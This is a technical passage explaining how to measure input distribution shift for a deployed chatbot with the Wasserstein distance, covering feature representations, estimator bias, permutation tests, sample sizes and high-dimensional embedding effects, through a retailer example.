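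Privacy rules and technical limits also keep some traffic out of the samples. The same researchers excluded temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models. A retailer that excluded messages with attachments would miss those from customers who send a photo of a swollen battery. If a filter removes a share f of both samples, the W1 for all traffic can exceed the W1 for the visible part by up to 2f, because no two embeddings are more than 2 apart. With f = 10%, the difference can be as large as 0.2, which is more than the shift during the hot summer.

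Both samples need the same filter, because a new filtering rule changes the mix of inputs in the sample even if customers behave as before. They also need the same de-identification, because replacing names and order numbers changes the text. OpenAI suspects that its de-identification made GPT-5.5 appear to fabricate facts more often than it did.

### What each representation picks up

Suppose that in one month the retailer's app starts adding a 60-word order summary to every message, many customers switch to Spanish, and the share of overheating prompts rises. The chatbot handles Spanish and English equally well and ignores the summary, so only the increase in overheating prompts raises the unsafe rate.

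Single features are the simplest representation. SafeML compares them one at a time, and for a single feature W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. If the retailer uses message length, the order summary alone produces a W1 of 60 words. If overheating messages are as long as routine ones, an increase in their number adds nothing to W1. Adding more features helps, but comparing each one separately misses changes in how they combine. Suppose 10% of messages mention a battery and 10% mention heat, independently, so that 1% mention both. If the same 10% of messages later mention both, messages about hot batteries have become ten times as common, but the distance on each feature is still zero.

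Sentence embeddings capture the topic, so they would show the rise in overheating prompts. An encoder trained to align languages places a Spanish translation close to the original, while one trained mainly on English may place it far away. Neither is right in every case. In the Hausa experiment, an encoder that placed translations close together would have missed a real danger for the five small models, and one that placed them far apart would have exaggerated the danger for the large model.

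Samples can also differ in language without anyone noticing. Seegmiller and Preum kept only prompts that a classifier had labelled as English, but one prompt from Paris that they print as an example is in French. Language may therefore account for part of the large shift they measured between regions.

Embeddings reflect many properties of a text, and the properties that change most may not affect the outcome. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) measured Wasserstein distances between text embeddings and compared them with the accuracy that detectors of AI-written text lost on new data. The rank correlation was about −0.37, so detectors tended to lose slightly less accuracy where the distance was larger.

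The model's own hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing a prompt, are closer to what determines its reply than an outside encoder's vectors are. Seegmiller and Preum average the final layer's vectors over each prompt to avoid depending on an outside encoder. However, hidden states can miss a danger that the model fails to recognize. If the chatbot has not learned that one charger is hazardous, it may represent questions about that charger much like questions about any other. Many operators also rent their model through an interface that does not expose hidden states.

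Output scores reduce each prompt to one or a few numbers, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe. A good classifier's scores would change for the overheating prompts but not for the order summary or the Spanish, though the distance would miss whatever the classifier misses. Scores that measure something other than safety can miss a shift entirely. Seegmiller and Preum tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, and found no more shift between groups of users than between random samples. MAUVE, a similarity score based on embeddings, averaged 0.61 between the groups and 0.96 between random samples, where 1 means no visible difference. The differences between groups also affected performance. When tested on one group's prompts, models trained on another group's prompts lost about 87% of comparisons to models trained on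 the tested group's own prompts.

Operators can combine several representations. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring models that improve themselves, tracks the length, line count and formatting of a model's responses separately from the W1 distance between their embeddings. If the retailer did the same for prompts, a jump of exactly 60 words would point to the app update.

### The ground distance and the scale of features

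The ground distance should be a metric, as W1 is. In particular, the distance between two points must never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between embeddings and the angle between them are both metrics. For vectors of length one, the angle in radians is between 1 and 1.57 times the straight-line distance. The two toy points are 1.2 apart in a straight line and 1.29 apart in angle, so using angles would raise the hot summer's W1 only from 0.18 to 0.19.

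Many tools use one minus the cosine similarity instead. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how far an injected instruction moves a prompt from its clean version. For vectors of length one, this quantity is half the squared straight-line distance. It violates the triangle inequality, which requires that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third. For vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°, the direct step from the first to the last is 0.50, but the two steps through the middle vector are only 0.13 each.

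The duality bound therefore does not apply. To use 1 − cos θ in place of d(x, y), the retailer would need a constant L such that r changes by at most L(1 − cos θ) between any two inputs separated by an angle θ. If we split the path between two such inputs into n equal steps, r can change by at most about Lθ²/(2n²) per step, or Lθ²/(2n) in total. This total shrinks to zero as n grows, so if inputs can lie anywhere on the sphere, r would have to be the same for all of them.

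A retailer whose software reports only C, the smallest average of one minus cosine similarity over all couplings, can still bound W1 under Euclidean distance, because Jensen's inequality gives W1 ≤ √(2C). In the toy version, C is 0.108, so the upper bound is 0.46, while the true W1 is 0.18.

Multiplying all coordinates by 10 makes W1 ten times larger and L ten times smaller, so the bound on the unsafe rate does not change. Scaling features separately, however, changes which shifts count most. Suppose the retailer describes each message by its length in words and by a flag that is 1 if the message is about overheating. If every message grows by two words and 15% of messages switch to overheating, the single-feature distances are 2 and 0.15, and length dominates. If each feature is first divided by its standard deviation in the reference set, say 40 words for length and 0.22 for a flag that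 is 1 in 5% of messages, the distances become 0.05 and about 0.7, and the topic dominates. Standardizing magnifies flags that are rare in the reference set, which is useful only if the rare topics are the dangerous ones.

The retailer should compute the scale once from the reference set and reuse it for every window. If it standardized each window by its own mean and standard deviation, it would erase any change in the mean or spread before measuring the distance.

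### Keeping the encoder fixed

A new version of the encoder gives the same texts different vectors. Suppose an update rotates the whole toy space by 90°, which leaves all distances between prompts unchanged. If the retailer then compares stored vectors from the old encoder with vectors from the new one, W1 is about 1.4 for identical traffic, almost eight times the distance for the hot summer.

Moving the embeddings can also break other safety tools that rely on them. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic comments from embeddings produced by two Qwen language models. They used 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and kept 2,000 for testing. They then disturbed the test embeddings and rescaled them to length one, without changing the classifiers.

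Without noise, the classifier ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 85% to 90% of the time. Random noise with a standard deviation below 0.01 in each coordinate lowered this rate by less than 5%, but a standard deviation of 0.028 lowered it to about 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence, so an operator watching its confidence could easily have missed the failure.

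The disturbances were larger than the abstract suggests. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.6 and turns a unit vector by about 31°, not the roughly 1° given in the abstract. Sahoo and colleagues also report near-random results after adding the same small vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain because this moves all the scores of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount and should hardly affect their ranking. They simulated all the disturbances and list the size of the changes in real updates as unknown. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but not that ordinary updates cause such failures.

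To keep its distances comparable, the retailer can store the encoder's exact version and embed a fixed set of texts every day. A change in those embeddings would reveal an unannounced update by a hosting company. When the retailer changes encoders, it should re-embed the reference set and the deployment window, then recalculate L and the shift budget. Re-embedding requires the original texts, so if privacy rules oblige the retailer to delete them, it has to keep the old encoder running until it has collected and graded a new reference set.

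If the representation is the chatbot's own hidden states, every update to the chatbot also changes the encoder. Embedding the old prompts again does not restore the certification, because the update can also change r(x), so the retailer has to test the new model.

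## Estimating the distance from samples and testing it against chance

The retailer observes only messages drawn from the distributions P and Q, not the distributions themselves. To estimate W1, it weights messages equally within the reference set and within the deployment window, then computes the distance between the two samples. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate.

### Sorting in one dimension

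Suppose the retailer represents each message by a classifier's output score. It can then sort both samples, pair the scores by rank, and average the gaps. If the reference scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and the deployment scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so W1 is 0.5/4 = 0.125.

To see why no other pairing does better, take any threshold, say 0.5. Three of the four reference scores lie below it but only two of the deployment scores do, so at least a quarter of the probability has to cross 0.5 under any pairing. Sorted pairs never send one score up across a threshold and another down across it, so they achieve this minimum at every threshold at once. Adding up the crossings over all thresholds gives

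W1 = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt,

where F(t) and G(t) are the shares of reference and deployment scores at or below t. Chewi and colleagues prove this formula for any two distributions on a line with finite means.

The integral is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, and it also works for samples of different sizes, which cannot be paired one to one. Suppose a fifth deployment message arrives with a score of 0.9:

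| Range of t | F(t), reference | G(t), deployment | Difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The areas add up to 0.2, so the extra message raises W1 from 0.125 to 0.2. Sorting n scores takes time proportional to n log n, so the calculation is practical even for millions of messages.

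### Solving for the transport plan in several dimensions

Embeddings have no natural order, so the retailer has to search for the best pairing. It first computes the cost matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the ground distance between reference message i and deployment message j. With m reference messages and n deployment messages, it then looks for the amounts X_ij of probability to move from i to j that

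minimize Σ C_ij X_ij, where each row of X sums to 1/m, each column sums to 1/n, and no X_ij is negative.

This is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. If the samples are the same size, some optimal solution pairs each reference message with exactly one deployment message. The problem is then to find the best assignment σ, and

W1 = min over σ of (1/n) Σ d(x_i, y_σ(i)).

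Pairing the closest messages first does not always give the smallest average distance. Suppose x₁ is 0.1 from y₁ and 0.3 from y₂, while x₂ is 0.2 from y₁ and 0.5 from y₂. Pairing x₁ with y₁ first leaves x₂ with y₂, for an average distance of 0.3. Pairing x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁ reduces the average to 0.25.

The textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes an exact algorithm that adds one pair at a time. It has n phases of at most n steps each, and every step scans up to n messages, so the number of operations grows as n³. The cost matrix takes up memory proportional to n². At 8 bytes per distance and a billion operations per second, this gives roughly:

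| Messages in each sample | Memory for the cost matrix | n³ operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 800 MB | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |

These times are only a rough guide, because the n³ count is an upper limit and leaves out constant factors. Exact solvers based on network flows are often faster in practice. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) notes that the Python library POT uses one such solver, a variant of the network simplex algorithm. With 2,000 messages per sample, the retailer needs only 32 MB and, by the n³ count, 8 seconds.

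Graphics processors (GPUs) raise the practical limit on sample size. In *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport*, Xu and Ma (2026) solve problems with 65,536 points on each side on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the largest they know of for a GPU solver that stores the cost matrix. With 16,384 points on each side, their solver took 2.3 to 5.3 seconds. They have no general proof that their iteration converges, so the solver regularly computes a lower bound on the optimal cost and stops once its plan's cost is close to that bound.

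At 100,000 points, the matrix alone would fill that GPU. A second version of their solver avoids storing the matrix by recomputing distances from the coordinates as needed, but they tested it only on points in two or three dimensions. By their operation count, computing each distance would take more than a hundred times as much work for embeddings with 768 coordinates as for points with three. *FlashSinkhorn 2* (2026) also puts the limit for solvers that store the matrix at about 100,000 points, and speeds up the Sinkhorn algorithm, an approximate method.

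### Why the estimate is too high on average

Suppose the retailer draws two messages from launch traffic and treats each as a sample. In the toy version, where 5% of messages are about overheating and lie 1.2 from the routine ones, the two messages differ in topic 9.5% of the time. The plug-in estimate is 1.2 when they differ and 0 when they match, so it averages 0.114 even though the true distance is zero.

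Larger samples reduce this error but never reverse its direction. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the plug-in estimate is the largest difference in sample averages that any function φ with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can achieve. If we fix φ before drawing the samples, the difference in its sample averages is correct on average:

E[ average of φ over the window − average of φ over the reference set ] = E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ].

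The plug-in estimate uses whichever φ happens to separate these particular samples best, so it is at least as large as the difference for the fixed φ. Its mean is therefore at least E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] for every φ, including the one for which this difference equals W1(P, Q). Hence

E[plug-in estimate] ≥ W1(P, Q).

The supremum in the dual formula for the Wasserstein distance is convex in the two distributions, so Jensen's inequality implies that the average estimate is at least as large as the true distance. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, give this proof for the squared 2-Wasserstein distance and note that it extends to any transport cost. The samples do not have to be independent. A single estimate can still fall below the true distance, because the inequality applies only to the mean.

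The chance level is the estimated distance between two samples from the same distribution. It varies from one pair of samples to the next, so the retailer needs to know both its average and how high it can go. In the toy version, the average for two samples of 2,000 messages from launch traffic is about 0.0066, and one pair in twenty exceeds 0.016. The shift budget was 0.003, so the estimate will usually exceed it even if nothing has changed. Bringing the average down to 0.003 would take nearly 10,000 messages in each sample. The toy version is the easiest case because its messages occupy only two points. Real embeddings almost never coincide, and in many dimensions the chance level is much higher.

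The chance level depends on the sample sizes and on P itself, so the retailer cannot look it up in a table. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) describes a modified Wasserstein statistic that removes the dependence on P, but only in one dimension. The retailer could also estimate the chance level by splitting the reference set in half and measuring the distance between the halves. This estimate is too high for full samples of 2,000 messages, because each half has only 1,000. In the toy version, it is about 40% too high.

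### The permutation test

A permutation test finds the chance level for the actual sample sizes by shuffling the labels "reference" and "deployment":

1. Compute the plug-in estimate for the real samples.
2. Pool all the messages, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled distances.
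5. Compute the p-value, (1 + number of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).
6. Report a shift if the p-value is at most α, the accepted rate of false alarms, for example 5%.

If 12 of 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000 = 0.013. In the toy version of the hot summer, the real distance is about 0.18 and the shuffled ones average about 0.01. Almost certainly no shuffled distance would reach 0.18, so the p-value would be 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles can give.

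We can check every possible relabelling of the two sets of four scores from the beginning of this section, because there are only 70 ways to split eight scores into two groups of four. The distance between the groups averages 0.22 and is never below 0.125, the distance between the real samples. The p-value is therefore 1, and the scores provide no evidence of a shift. The maximum distance, 0.525, occurs only in the two relabellings that separate the four lowest scores from the four highest. Even that distance would have had a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03, so samples this small can reveal only the most extreme shifts.

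The test is valid because, if P and Q are equal and the messages are independent, the real labels are one more random shuffle. The real distance is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 distances, apart from ties, so the chance that it falls in the top 5% is at most 5%. Maillard and Saumard (2026), in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference*, note that this holds for W1 with any distribution P and any number of shuffles. The test also needs no correction for the upward bias, because that bias affects the real and shuffled distances alike.

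The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) discusses this formula for randomly drawn shuffles. Without the added 1, a retailer using 20 shuffles would report a shift whenever at most one shuffled distance was at least as large as the real one. If nothing had changed, this would happen with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of the intended 5%.

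Every step that uses the labels has to be repeated for every shuffle. For example, if the retailer scales its features by their standard deviations in the reference set, the real reference set determines the scale and the shuffled groups don't. The retailer should either recompute the scale for every shuffle or take it from a separate, earlier sample. An encoder that processes each message on its own, without using the labels, doesn't cause this problem. With such an encoder, the retailer can compute the distances between all 4,000 pooled messages once, store them in 128 MB, and reuse them. Only the search for the best assignment has to be repeated, and at 8 seconds per search, 999 shuffles take a little over two hours.

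### When messages depend on each other

A permutation test checks whether data are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering is equally probable, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Messages from the same conversation are not exchangeable with the rest of the data, because they share a topic and all arrive in the same sample. Shuffling spreads them across both groups, which evens out the topics and makes the shuffled distances too small. The test can then indicate a shift even if P and Q are equal.

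Suppose each sample of 2,000 messages consists of 200 conversations with ten messages each. In the toy version, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 15% if messages within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, and more than 50% if every conversation stays on one topic.

The retailer can fix this by shuffling whole conversations, so that all messages in a conversation keep the same label. If some customers start many conversations, it should shuffle all of each customer's conversations together.

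Shuffling within groups can also test whether anything has changed besides a shift that is already known. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) sorts data into bins and permutes only within each bin, which keeps the p-value valid as long as the members of a bin are exchangeable. If many customers have switched from English to Spanish, the retailer could shuffle messages only with others in the same language. The change of language then raises both the real and the shuffled distances, so a low p-value suggests that something else has changed too.

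Dependence can also come from outside the conversations. A news report about battery fires might prompt hundreds of unrelated customers to write on the same day. Shuffling whole days would account for this but leave few units to shuffle. The retailer can test for correlation over time, but finding none proves little, because *DOMIC* (2026) shows that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single record.

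### What the test can detect

The test's power depends on how large the shift is relative to the random variation between samples. With 2,000 messages in each sample and a 5% false alarm rate, the toy version has about 80% power to detect a rise in the share of overheating prompts from 5% to 7%. That rise is a W1 of about 0.025, eight times the shift budget. A shift equal to the budget would trigger the test only 6% or 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

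Maillard and Saumard prove that in one dimension, the smallest shift the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of messages, so halving it takes four times as many messages. Above two dimensions, halving it usually takes more than four times as many.

Caron and colleagues analyse a related test, which compares a batch of m new inputs with a model fitted to the training data. Their statistic is √m times the Wasserstein distance, and they use the training data to set the threshold. They state that the power tends to 1 if √m · W grows without limit as m increases, where W is the true distance. If √m · W tends to zero, the power does not exceed the false-alarm rate. In intermediate cases, it settles between the false-alarm rate and 1.

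Their proof starts from the triangle inequality. The distance from the batch to the model is at least W minus the sampling error, which is the distance from the batch to the distribution it came from. They then assume that √m times the sampling error stays bounded. This is reasonable in one dimension, but in three or more the sampling error can shrink more slowly than 1/√m, in which case the product grows. A fixed shift will still show up with enough data, but the 1/√m rule does not give the amount needed.

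A test can have high power even when √m · W tends to zero, contrary to another claim by Caron and colleagues. For example, if an app update added an invisible character to every message and this barely moved the embeddings, W1 would be tiny, but a program that searched for the character would detect the change from a single message.

Their experiments are small and do not show how well the test works on samples of text. In one, they generated 500 training points, each with 100 features, from two hidden factors, then shifted the factors in half of 100 new batches. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the factors and calculated distances with a formula for Gaussians, so they did not have to solve the transport problem. All the distances they tried, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, separated shifted from unshifted batches well once the shift was large.

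The other experiment used a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and mixed in images of clothing from Fashion MNIST. The Wasserstein score ranked a random clothing image as more unusual than a random digit 85.3% of the time, compared with 84.8% for entropy, 84.5% for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 79.9% for the classifier's highest class probability. These figures are reported without margins of error. The score measures the classifier's confidence on one image by how far its probabilities are from uniform. It does not compare two samples of inputs, so the result is not evidence for the theorem.

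### Testing against the budget

A low p-value is evidence of a shift, but the retailer also needs to know whether the shift exceeds its budget, which a p-value does not measure. With a million messages in each sample, a rise in overheating prompts from 5% to 5.1% would typically give a p-value of about 0.001, even though it uses only 40% of the budget. With 2,000 messages, a shift well beyond the budget can easily give a p-value of 0.3.

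To answer the budget question, the retailer needs a confidence interval for W1 or a test for a relevant difference, meaning one larger than a set amount. Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk (2022) mention both as applications of the estimated distance in *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity*.

A simple upper limit follows from the upward bias. No two embeddings are more than 2 apart, so replacing one of n messages changes the plug-in estimate by at most 2/n. For independent messages, McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the estimate falls more than t below its mean with a probability of at most exp(−nt²/4). For n = 2,000, this probability is 5% at t = 0.077. Since the mean is at least W1, the retailer can be 95% confident that

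W1 ≤ plug-in estimate + 0.077.

The allowance of 0.077 is far larger than the budget of 0.003, so this method can never show with 2,000 messages that a shift is within the budget. Just reducing the allowance to 0.003 would take about 1.3 million messages in each sample.

To get a lower limit on the true distance, we have to subtract the distance that arises by chance between samples of the same traffic. Let A and A′ be separate samples of launch traffic and B a sample of summer traffic, all of the same size. Papp and Sherlock prove for the 2-Wasserstein distance that the distance between B and A, minus the distance between A′ and A, is on average no larger than the true distance. Their argument also works for W1. By the triangle inequality, the difference is at most the distance between B and A′. The average difference does not depend on how B and A′ are related, so we can imagine drawing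 their inputs in pairs from the transport plan. These pairs are W1 apart on average, so the average difference is at most W1.

Applying McDiarmid's inequality to this difference gives an allowance of 0.134 for samples of 2,000. In the toy version of the hot summer, the distance from B to A is about 0.18 and the chance level is about 0.007, which leaves 0.173. Subtracting the allowance gives 0.039, so the retailer can be 95% confident that W1 is at least 0.039, which is 13 times the budget.

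## Why the estimate says little on high-dimensional text embeddings

The toy version has only two points, so its chance level stays below 0.01 for 2,000 messages. With full embeddings, a message lies some distance from the message it is matched with in the other sample even if the distribution hasn't changed, and that distance depends on how densely the messages fill the space.

### How the error depends on the dimension

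Suppose prompts fall evenly over a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1, and n of them form the reference set. Draw a ball of radius ε around each reference prompt. Together the balls have a volume of at most n · V · ε^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If we choose ε so that this total is one half, at least half of the cube lies more than ε from every reference prompt. Any transport plan between the whole cube and the reference set then has to move half of the probability by more than ε, so W1 is more than ε/2. Solving for ε gives

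ε = (1/(2V))^(1/d) · n^(−1/d).

With 2,000 prompts, ε is about 0.009 in two dimensions and 0.40 in ten. Halving ε takes 2^d times as many prompts, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. By Jensen's inequality, the prompts are on average at least as far from a deployment window sampled from the same cube as they are from the full distribution.

Chewi and colleagues prove that the error is never much worse than this. For any distribution on the cube, the expected distance between a sample and the distribution is at most a constant times √d times

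- n^(−1/2) in one dimension,
- (log n / n)^(1/2) in two dimensions,
- n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions,

and no better rate holds for all distributions.

A slightly cruder version of their argument shows why the dimension matters. We cut the cube into small cubes with sides of length 2^(−j), match as much probability as possible within each one, and move the surplus to other cubes nearby. There are 2^(dj) small cubes, and the sampling errors in their shares of the probability add up to about 2^(dj/2)/√n. Correcting these errors moves probability a distance proportional to 2^(−j), so cubes of this size contribute about 2^(j(d/2 − 1))/√n to the total Wasserstein distance. In one dimension, the contribution shrinks as the cubes get smaller, so the large cubes dominate and the total is about 1/√n. In two dimensions, every size contributes equally, which adds a logarithmic factor. In three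 or more, the smallest cubes dominate. We can stop subdividing when each cube holds about one prompt, which happens when its sides have length n^(−1/d), so the total is also about n^(−1/d).

### The limit for every estimator

Replacing the plug-in estimate with another estimator does not solve this problem in general. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2019) shows that, for any estimator that uses n samples from each distribution, some pair of distributions on the d-dimensional unit cube, with d ≥ 3, gives an expected error of at least a constant times (n log n)^(−1/d). The logarithm makes little difference; for 2,000 samples in 22 dimensions, it lowers the factor from 0.71 to 0.65.

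Until then, the best known lower bound on the error was of order n^(−3/(2d)). An estimator that reached this bound would have needed 26,000 times as much data to halve its error in 22 dimensions, whereas the plug-in estimate needs 4.2 million times as much. Niles-Weed and Rigollet closed this gap for all Wasserstein distances, and Liang concurrently proved a slightly weaker bound for W1.

Smoothing the samples before comparing them does not help either, unless we know the distributions are smooth. *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (Singh and Póczos, 2018) studies the related problem of reconstructing a distribution from a sample, and shows that if we assume only that extreme values are rare, the raw sample is typically as good a reconstruction as any, up to a constant factor.

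These are worst-case results, known as minimax bounds. An estimator can do better on pairs of distributions with a known structure, for example if they differ in only a few directions. The projection methods in the next section rely on this.

### Intrinsic dimension

The d in these rates can be smaller than the length of the embedding. Singh and Póczos express their rates through the covering number, the smallest number of pieces of diameter at most ε that together contain all possible inputs. If the covering number grows like (1/ε)^s as ε shrinks, with s above 2, the error falls like n^(−1/s), however many coordinates the vectors have. For example, a sheet of paper crumpled into a ball sits in three-dimensional space, but covering it takes about (1/ε)² patches of diameter ε, so s is 2.

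If the inputs occupy only k separate points, as in the toy version, where k = 2, the covering number stops growing at k and the error is at most of order √(k/n). Singh and Póczos also note that the error often falls faster in small samples than in large ones. This would happen with tightly clustered messages. More data reduces the error quickly as long as the error in each cluster's share is larger than the distances within clusters, and more slowly once the variation within clusters dominates. A retailer that extrapolated from the first few thousand messages could therefore badly underestimate how many it needs.

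*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of embeddings of 10,000 English Wikipedia texts. It used TwoNN, which compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. If the points lie evenly on a surface of dimension d, the probability that the second distance is more than t times the first is t^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 and 1.03 for d = 22. TwoNN finds the d that best fits the observed ratios.

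The encoders they tested include several that take a written instruction, such as a request to embed the text for clustering. The results range from 10.8 to 81.4:

| Encoder and purpose of the instruction | Length of embedding | Intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2, clustering | 3,584 | 10.8 | 1,800 times as much |
| gte-Qwen2, classification | 3,584 | 22 | 4.2 million times as much |
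| gte-Qwen2, sentence similarity | 3,584 | 38.5 | 380 billion times as much |
| SFR-2, search queries | 4,096 | 81.4 | 3 × 10²⁴ times as much |

The last column is 2^d. If the retailer starts with 2,000 messages in each sample, it needs about 3.5 million in each to halve the error at dimension 10.8, and 8.4 billion at dimension 22.

The intrinsic dimension is thus far below the length of the embedding. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also found that gte-Qwen2 lost little accuracy on text classification when they kept only the first 8 of its 3,584 numbers. Customer messages to an electronics shop probably vary less than Wikipedia, so their dimension may be lower still. But even with ten dimensions the error is very hard to reduce, and the instruction alone more than tripled the dimension for the same texts and encoder.

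In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) ran a simulation with a similar dimension. They drew pairs of samples from a single 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so the true distance was zero. They chose 20 dimensions because earlier research had put the intrinsic dimension of common image collections at about 20. Even with 10,000 points in each sample, the estimate remained far from zero. By extending the trend, they calculated that an error of 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points and an error of 0.01 more than 10⁴⁰. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is rough, but it is consistent with the theoretical rate of n^(−1/20), at which each tenfold reduction in the error takes 10²⁰ times as much data.

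### A shift hidden by the distances

An example with 1,000 dimensions shows how a large chance level affects the estimate of a real shift. Let P be a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q be the same distribution moved by a distance of 1 in some direction. The true W1 is exactly 1. Moving every point by the shift gives an average distance of 1, and no transport plan can have a smaller average because the mean of the distribution has to move that far.

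The difference between two points, one drawn from each distribution, has variance 2 in each coordinate. Without the shift, the typical distance between the points is therefore √2000 ≈ 44.72. With the shift, it is √2001 ≈ 44.73, so a W1 of 1 changes the typical distance by about 0.01.

The plug-in estimate uses the best pairing rather than a random one, so the pairs are somewhat closer in both cases. With 2,000 points in each sample, this lowers both averages by roughly 2 to 3, but the difference between them remains close to 0.01. The retailer would see an estimate of about 42 whether the true distance was 0 or 1. If it was 1, subtracting the chance level would leave only about 0.01.

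The samples contain clear evidence of the shift. The squared distance between the two sample means would rise from about 1 to about 2, which is far more than it varies by chance. In the estimated W1, the many small differences between individual points obscure this evidence.

### Distance concentration

The example works because nearly all the distances are alike, an effect called distance concentration. As the dimension grows, the differences between distances become small compared with the distances themselves. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points from a standard Gaussian. In 3 dimensions the distances start near zero, while in 300 dimensions none is below 20 and most are around 25.

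Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the rate. The squared distance between two points is a sum of squared differences, one for each of m coordinates. If these are independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance grows like √(mμ) while its standard deviation stays near σ/(2√μ). The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is then

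σ/(2μ) · 1/√m.

For the standard Gaussian this is 0.71/√m, so the distances in the 1,000-dimensional example vary by only about 2% around their mean.

Lopez Fune also measured the relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest points divided by the distance to the nearest. In simulations with 500 points and up to 10,000 dimensions, it fell towards zero for distributions of very different shapes.

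If every reference message were the same distance c from every deployment message, every pairing would have an average distance of c, so the estimate would be c however the deployment inputs had changed. W1 would then be as uninformative about free text as total variation.

Distances between text embeddings concentrate less than the formula predicts. The formula assumes independent coordinates, but an embedding's coordinates depend on each other, and data with an intrinsic dimension of 22 should concentrate more like 22 independent coordinates than like 3,584. At m = 22, the Gaussian ratio is 15%. Nielsen and colleagues measured distances between short passages using the last-token vectors of five language models. For every model, the distances were well above zero but spread more widely than in the 300-dimensional Gaussian. For book passages represented by Pythia, for instance, every distance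 was above 15 and only two were below 20.

### Anisotropy

Embeddings can also crowd into part of the space, a property called anisotropy. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured it for 19 encoders on sentence pairs from seven datasets. One measure is the average cosine similarity between random pairs, which is close to zero if the vectors point in all directions equally. For vectors of length one, an average similarity of c means that the average squared distance is 2 − 2c, which gives the typical distances in this table:

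| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Typical distance | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.09 | 41% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.78 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 1.18 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 1.40 | 0.4% |

A W1 of 0.05 is more than half the typical distance between two texts under GPT-2, but less than 4% of the typical distance under all-MiniLM-L6. Switching from all-MiniLM-L6 to GPT-2 would shrink a retailer's distances, but also its shift budget. If one prompt that never gets an unsafe reply lies 0.09 from one that always does, the Lipschitz constant is at least 11 and the budget is at most 0.00014.

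E5-large and GPT-2 embeddings are anisotropic in different ways. The E5-large vectors share a common direction, but the differences between them are spread over many coordinates. In GPT-2, a single coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance, and the embeddings effectively occupy only about two of their 768 dimensions. This concentration lowers the intrinsic dimension and makes W1 easier to estimate, but the estimate then mostly reflects changes in that one coordinate.

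Such dominant directions carry little meaning. When Parupudi removed the ten highest-variance directions from the nine most lopsided encoders, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the datasets' own similarity labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect on these encoders. On the ten encoders with a more even spread, removing the top directions slightly lowered the correlation, so those directions did carry meaning.

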